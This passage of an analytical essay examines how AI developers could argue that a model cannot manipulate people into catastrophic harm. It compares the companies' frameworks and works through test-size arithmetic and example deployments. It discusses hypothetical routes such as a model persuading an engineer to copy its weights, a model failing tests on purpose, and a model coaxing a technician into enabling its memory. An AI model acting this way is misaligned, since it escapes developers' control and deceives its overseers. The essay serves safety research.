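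The backup request is both rare and simple, since it happens once and consists of a short message. Anthropic rates none of its eight routes as both rare and simple, although one, sabotage at other AI companies, has no fixed rating. In the route where a model steals its own weights, Anthropic rates the actions as rare but highly complex, because the model would need considerable planning and knowledge of the company's systems. The discussion of that route doesn't mention an employee who copies the weights for the model, though her help might make the job much simpler. Anthropic does mention social engineering in two other routes, as something that could contribute to sabotage of its research or code.

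Anthropic reasonably replies that a stolen copy of Opus 4.6 would probably not achieve much. The company thinks the copy would struggle to pay for its own computing power and would be relatively unlikely to cause a catastrophe. This argument relies on what the model is unable to do after the theft, so it gets weaker as models improve. It could also have the same gap, since a model that can persuade someone to copy its weights might also persuade someone to pay for its computing power.

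Anthropic published its next report on 14 August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". The August report still has eight routes, including undermining government decisions. Its structure is more formal, with separate arguments about different kinds of misalignment and about harm that follows none of the eight routes.

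Anthropic's central claim in August is that its models are unlikely to be able to reason, plan or act against the company in secret. This is a claim about inability to conceal, not inability to influence people. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe and that current models can't yet do so. The strength of that argument depends on whether the model has to do all of those things itself. As in February, Anthropic also makes an argument about opportunity, that use of its models outside the company is less risky because it is smaller in volume and more cautious.

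The three companies compare as follows:

| Company | Testing for manipulation | Manipulation by people who misuse a model | Influence by a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Tests that include human participants | Exploratory threshold in its main framework | No threshold |
| OpenAI | Prefers monitoring after release | A systemic risk with no tiers, outside its main framework | Extortion and theft count as loss of control |
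| Anthropic | Simulated influence campaigns | Assessed outside its main framework | Covers government decisions, and relies mainly on propensity |

### Should persuasion have a threshold of its own?

OpenAI's preference for acting after release is easiest to defend for influence operations. An operation's success depends on its accounts, its audience and how well its operators coordinate, and a test of the model alone can't show much about these. Weak real-world results so far also suggest that a persuasive model isn't enough to swing an election. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators, or as a matter for its usage rules. Krishna added that AI's persuasive power in areas such as politics was "still a contested issue".

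A defender could also argue that a bad threshold is worse than none. If nobody can measure the most a model could persuade someone to do, a company might run a weak test, get a low score and announce that the model is safe.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was among those who objected to the change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called including persuasion one of the very good things about OpenAI's first framework, and said other companies' frameworks lacked it. Google DeepMind added its threshold five months after OpenAI's change. Mowshowitz also considers it a doomed approach to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail". That remark was mainly about models operating autonomously, but it applies at least as well to persuasion, because a model can invent a different pretext for every person it talks to.

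The critics have the better argument in cases where one person's action would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Monitoring after release belongs in a control argument, and developers of open-weight models can't rely on it.

Because OpenAI has no threshold for manipulation, it also doesn't have to do anything before release when the evidence about a model's ability to manipulate people is unclear. OpenAI treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and where thresholds exist, it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed one because it could not rule this out. It took this kind of uncertainty seriously in its August 2026 announcement about hacking.

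## What would a credible claim of inability have to show?

None of the three companies has spelled out what evidence would show that a model can't manipulate people into causing serious harm. Dassanayake and colleagues come closest. They consider a model used inside an AI company, where the people it could manipulate are the company's own staff, and describe two ways to argue that it would fail to manipulate them. The developer can argue this directly, by showing that the model fails even when testers draw out its best performance, or indirectly, by showing that it lacks some other ability that manipulation requires.

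### Failing the test

Direct tests need human participants and scenarios that resemble the work the model will actually do. Safety training usually discourages manipulation, so Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing a version without that training, training the model further to manipulate, or finding prompts that get around its refusals. Testers also have to check that the model isn't failing on purpose, for example by adding random noise to its weights. A weak model should get steadily worse, while one that is failing on purpose may improve at first because the noise disrupts the behavior that was hiding its ability.

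As an example of a passing result, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. If the model never succeeds, the number of trials *n* that this requires is given by

$$(1-0.001)^n = 0.01$$

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.999} \approx 4{,}603$$

This is the reasoning behind the rule of three, with a stricter level of confidence. If each trial needs a new person, a set of ten tasks would take about 46,000 people. Google DeepMind's nine manipulation studies had 10,101 participants, enough for two tasks. A single success would raise the requirement for that task to about 6,600 trials. Even a model whose true success rate was one-tenth of the threshold would have a 37% chance of succeeding at least once in 4,603 trials.

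A developer whose model passed would still have to work out how often the model could try. At a success rate of 0.1%, a million attempts produce about a thousand successes, and 693 attempts are enough for an even chance of at least one. If only 50 employees can copy the model's weights, and the model can try each of them once, the chance of losing the weights is lower but still about 5%. The threshold means little unless the safety case also limits the number of attempts, and that limit depends on where the company deploys the model.

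The choice of tasks matters too. When Dassanayake and colleagues wrote their paper in July 2025, nobody had tested whether a model could manipulate people into helping it with a misaligned goal, such as disabling oversight or stealing its weights. Experiments since then have mostly tested whether models can get people to give things like signatures and small donations.

### Missing prerequisites

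The indirect argument is cheaper because it can use tests without human participants. Dassanayake and colleagues list three abilities that a manipulator would need:

- *Situational awareness* is a model's understanding of what it is and where it is running. Inside a company, this would include knowing which staff have administrator rights and where the weights are.
- *Strategic planning* means making a plan, changing it when something goes wrong, and pursuing it across separate conversations and copies of the model.
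- *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel, and how they will react.

Dassanayake and colleagues consider this argument weaker than the direct one because it assumes the list covers every way a model could manipulate someone. They also warn that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A model that understands people but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation.

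In July 2025 they thought developers could still rely on inability, partly because models had only basic knowledge of themselves and struggled with long-term plans. This is much harder to defend for the best models now. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of its 11 situational-awareness challenges. According to the company's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the next version succeeded almost 100% of the time on three challenges that no other model had solved consistently. It was inconsistent on the rest and stayed below the company's alert threshold. Those results date from February, and the company has since published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a newer model.

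Models have also become better at planning, judging by the simulated influence campaign that Claude Mythos 5.1 ran and the simulated company network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into. A developer might still be able to show that a small model can't plan, but couldn't show that about either of these two.

Developers are also trying to build these abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers point out that an agent with situational awareness can do more useful work on its own, and that even a chatbot benefits from theory of mind. Google DeepMind expected its argument to hold for the model's immediate successors over the following four months, but gave no measurable sign of when it would stop holding.

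### Are the prerequisites really necessary?

An indirect argument also fails if the model could cause severe harm without the ability it lacks. In its case, Google DeepMind assumed that a model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause such harm. Barrett and colleagues object that in 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers after passing the ordinary checks, though nobody had hidden anything.

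Persuasion may require less theory of mind than it seems to. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, in a game where a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target knows only some of the facts and starts out preferring a different proposal. Revealing two particular facts will switch the target to the persuader's proposal, but revealing everything will make it pick the third. To win reliably, the persuader has to find out what the target knows and cares about, and reveal only what helps.

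In some games, the researchers gave the persuader this information at the start. They also used three kinds of target. The first was a bot that answered questions truthfully, volunteered no information and always chose the proposal that best fitted its assigned preferences.

| Target | Persuader had to find out the target's views (o3 / humans) | Persuader already had them (o3 / humans) |
|---|---|---|
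| Bot | 6% / 29% | 65% / 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% / 34% | 66% / 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% / 37% | 94% / 54% |

When o3 had to find out the bot's views, it did no better than chance. But it persuaded real people about as often as human persuaders did, and its leads of 17 and 6 points in the first column could be due to chance. A developer who ran only the bot test might have wrongly concluded that o3 couldn't persuade people whose views it had to find out. o3 asked people very few questions and gave them a lot of facts. This approach failed with the bot, but people tolerated the extra facts and may have volunteered some of what o3 needed to know.

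The groups were small (the 94% is 17 games out of 18), and choosing a policy in a game is different from handing over a password. A month-long deception may well require the understanding that o3 lacked. But a low score for theory of mind is not enough to show that a model can't persuade people.

### What hacking tests have that persuasion tests lack

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. The developer describes ways the model could contribute to harm, called risk models, then chooses proxy tasks for each one, sets a passing score and runs the tests. The table applies the same steps to persuasion.

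| Step | Hacking | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | A non-expert uses the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure | The model gets an engineer to copy its weights |
| Proxy task | Find a piece of text hidden in a practice system | No established task |
| Threshold | What a cybersecurity apprentice can do | No established levels of difficulty |
| Evaluation | Automatic scoring or trials with people | Trials with people |

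The proxy task is the step that has no proper counterpart for persuasion, because nobody has found a harmless request that a model would have to fail at if it could not get people to do something catastrophic. Without such a task, there is nothing to set a threshold on.

The problem is smaller when the person doesn't know that the request is dangerous. A company could test the backup example on its own engineers by replacing the real folder with a dummy, much as many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails. The engineers would face almost the same decision as in the real case. But there may be only 50 such engineers, and even if all of them refused, the company could conclude with 99% confidence only that the success rate was below about 9%.

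Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest risk models, because an AI that fails at those is unlikely to succeed at harder ones. In hacking, these are the attacks that need the least skill. In persuasion, the easiest is probably an ordinary request to a trusting person who already has the necessary access, and even a fairly weak model might succeed at that.

The template from Goemans and colleagues relies on monitoring as well as inability. Nobody can list new kinds of cyberattack in advance, so the developer has to watch for them after release and take the model offline if necessary. Pretexts for manipulating people are even harder to list, so a similar argument about persuasion would have to rely much more on monitoring.

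Reassuring test results may also be weak evidence of what a model can do in deployment. Barrett and colleagues judged that Google DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use.

### A small model in a library

Suppose a library service runs a small open-weight model to help its 200 staff search the catalogue. The model forgets each chat when it ends, and it can't browse the web, save files or send messages. An argument that it could not cause a catastrophe through these people might look like this:

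| Claim | Evidence available |
|---|---|
| The model can reach only 200 people | Account records |
| None of them is in a position to cause a catastrophe | Job descriptions and access rights, which don't cover their lives outside work |
| It can't work on anyone over several weeks | It has no memory and nowhere to leave a note |
| It can't get anyone to do something seriously dangerous in one chat | Experiments in which small models changed opinions by a few points, but no tests of dangerous requests |
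| Nobody will change the set-up | Rules about who can alter the software |

The limits on users do most of the work. Suppose the model tries each person once a year and succeeds 0.1% of the time, and that one person in 100,000 is well placed. The expected number of successes with a well-placed person is

$$200 \times 0.001 \times 0.00001 = 0.000002$$

or two in a million per year. If every such success led to a catastrophe, this would still be 20 times the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case. The library could reduce it much further by checking that none of the 200 is well placed. For this model, a staff list may be better evidence than a persuasion experiment.

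The weakest part of the argument is the claim that nobody will change the set-up. People tend to extend useful tools, and the library might later connect the model to email or open it to the public. The argument would then need rewriting, even though the model was the same. The argument also covers only the library's copy, and anyone else can download the weights and run them with a memory and an internet connection.

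### An assistant with a billion users

Now consider an assistant with 1.2 billion weekly users. It remembers past conversations and can read many users' email.

| Claim | Evidence available |
|---|---|
| It can't get well-placed people to do dangerous things | No direct tests, and strong results on small requests |
| It lacks a prerequisite for manipulation | Weak and getting weaker for the best models |
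| It can't keep a plan going for weeks | Inconclusive results from simulated campaigns |
| It can't find the right people without someone exposing it | Plausible for sinister requests, but not for routine ones |
| The people it persuades couldn't complete the harm | Good for some harms, such as those that need several people's approval |

The first claim is the weakest. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro changed people's beliefs more effectively than non-AI material did, with a maximum odds ratio of 3.6. This matches the result for Gemini 3 Pro and is below the company's alert threshold. But a model can be persuasive without reaching that threshold, so the result doesn't support a claim of inability.

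More testing could not fill the gap. Suppose the assistant has 12,000 well-placed users, as in the earlier example, and tries each of them once a year. To keep the expected number of successes below one in ten million per year, its success rate would have to be below

$$\frac{0.0000001}{12{,}000} \approx 8 \times 10^{-12}$$

Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 550 billion trials without a success, or more than 60 for every person alive.

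Access to email makes a claim of inability harder to support, because an assistant that has read someone's messages may already know what they want, much as o3 knew the target's views from the start in some of the games. The developer's most promising claim is the last one in the table, which corresponds to the final two factors in the four-factor chain. The developer would have to defend that claim separately for each kind of harm, and might not be able to do so for harms such as stealing the weights.

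### The model or its setting

The library's argument depends mostly on how the library deploys its model. Installing a far more persuasive model would invalidate only the claim about what the model can do in a single chat. If the developer of the popular assistant switched to the library's small model, it would still have to account for the assistant's billion users, memory and access to email.

Clymer and colleagues classify an argument that relies on restricting the model as a control argument rather than an inability argument, so the developer also has to show that nobody can steal the weights and run the model without those restrictions.

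*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes a system that can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used" from a capable system under restrictions. But its example of the first kind includes safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, even though somebody with the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

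An argument about the setting is acceptable. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases in other industries always concern a particular system in a particular context. They criticise AI developers for relying on tests at the time of release, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. By that standard, the decision to give the library's model no memory is a good safety measure.

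But the developer then has to describe the setting precisely. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind's case covered the model alone or also its tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They also noticed that an argument presented as one about inability relied partly on human oversight. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which builds on the same case, relies more on control and other safeguards. It concludes that many of the remaining objections "would be fatal for an inability argument alone" and that there is a strong case for dropping the inability part altogether.

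The model could also persuade people to remove the limits on its setting. Suppose one of the library's 200 users is the technician who can turn on the model's memory or connect it to email. The model could tell her that it would find books faster with a record of past searches, which might be true. The library's argument would then depend on her saying no, and so again on how persuasive the model is. The library could avoid this by giving control of the settings to someone who never uses the model and doesn't take requests from people who do.
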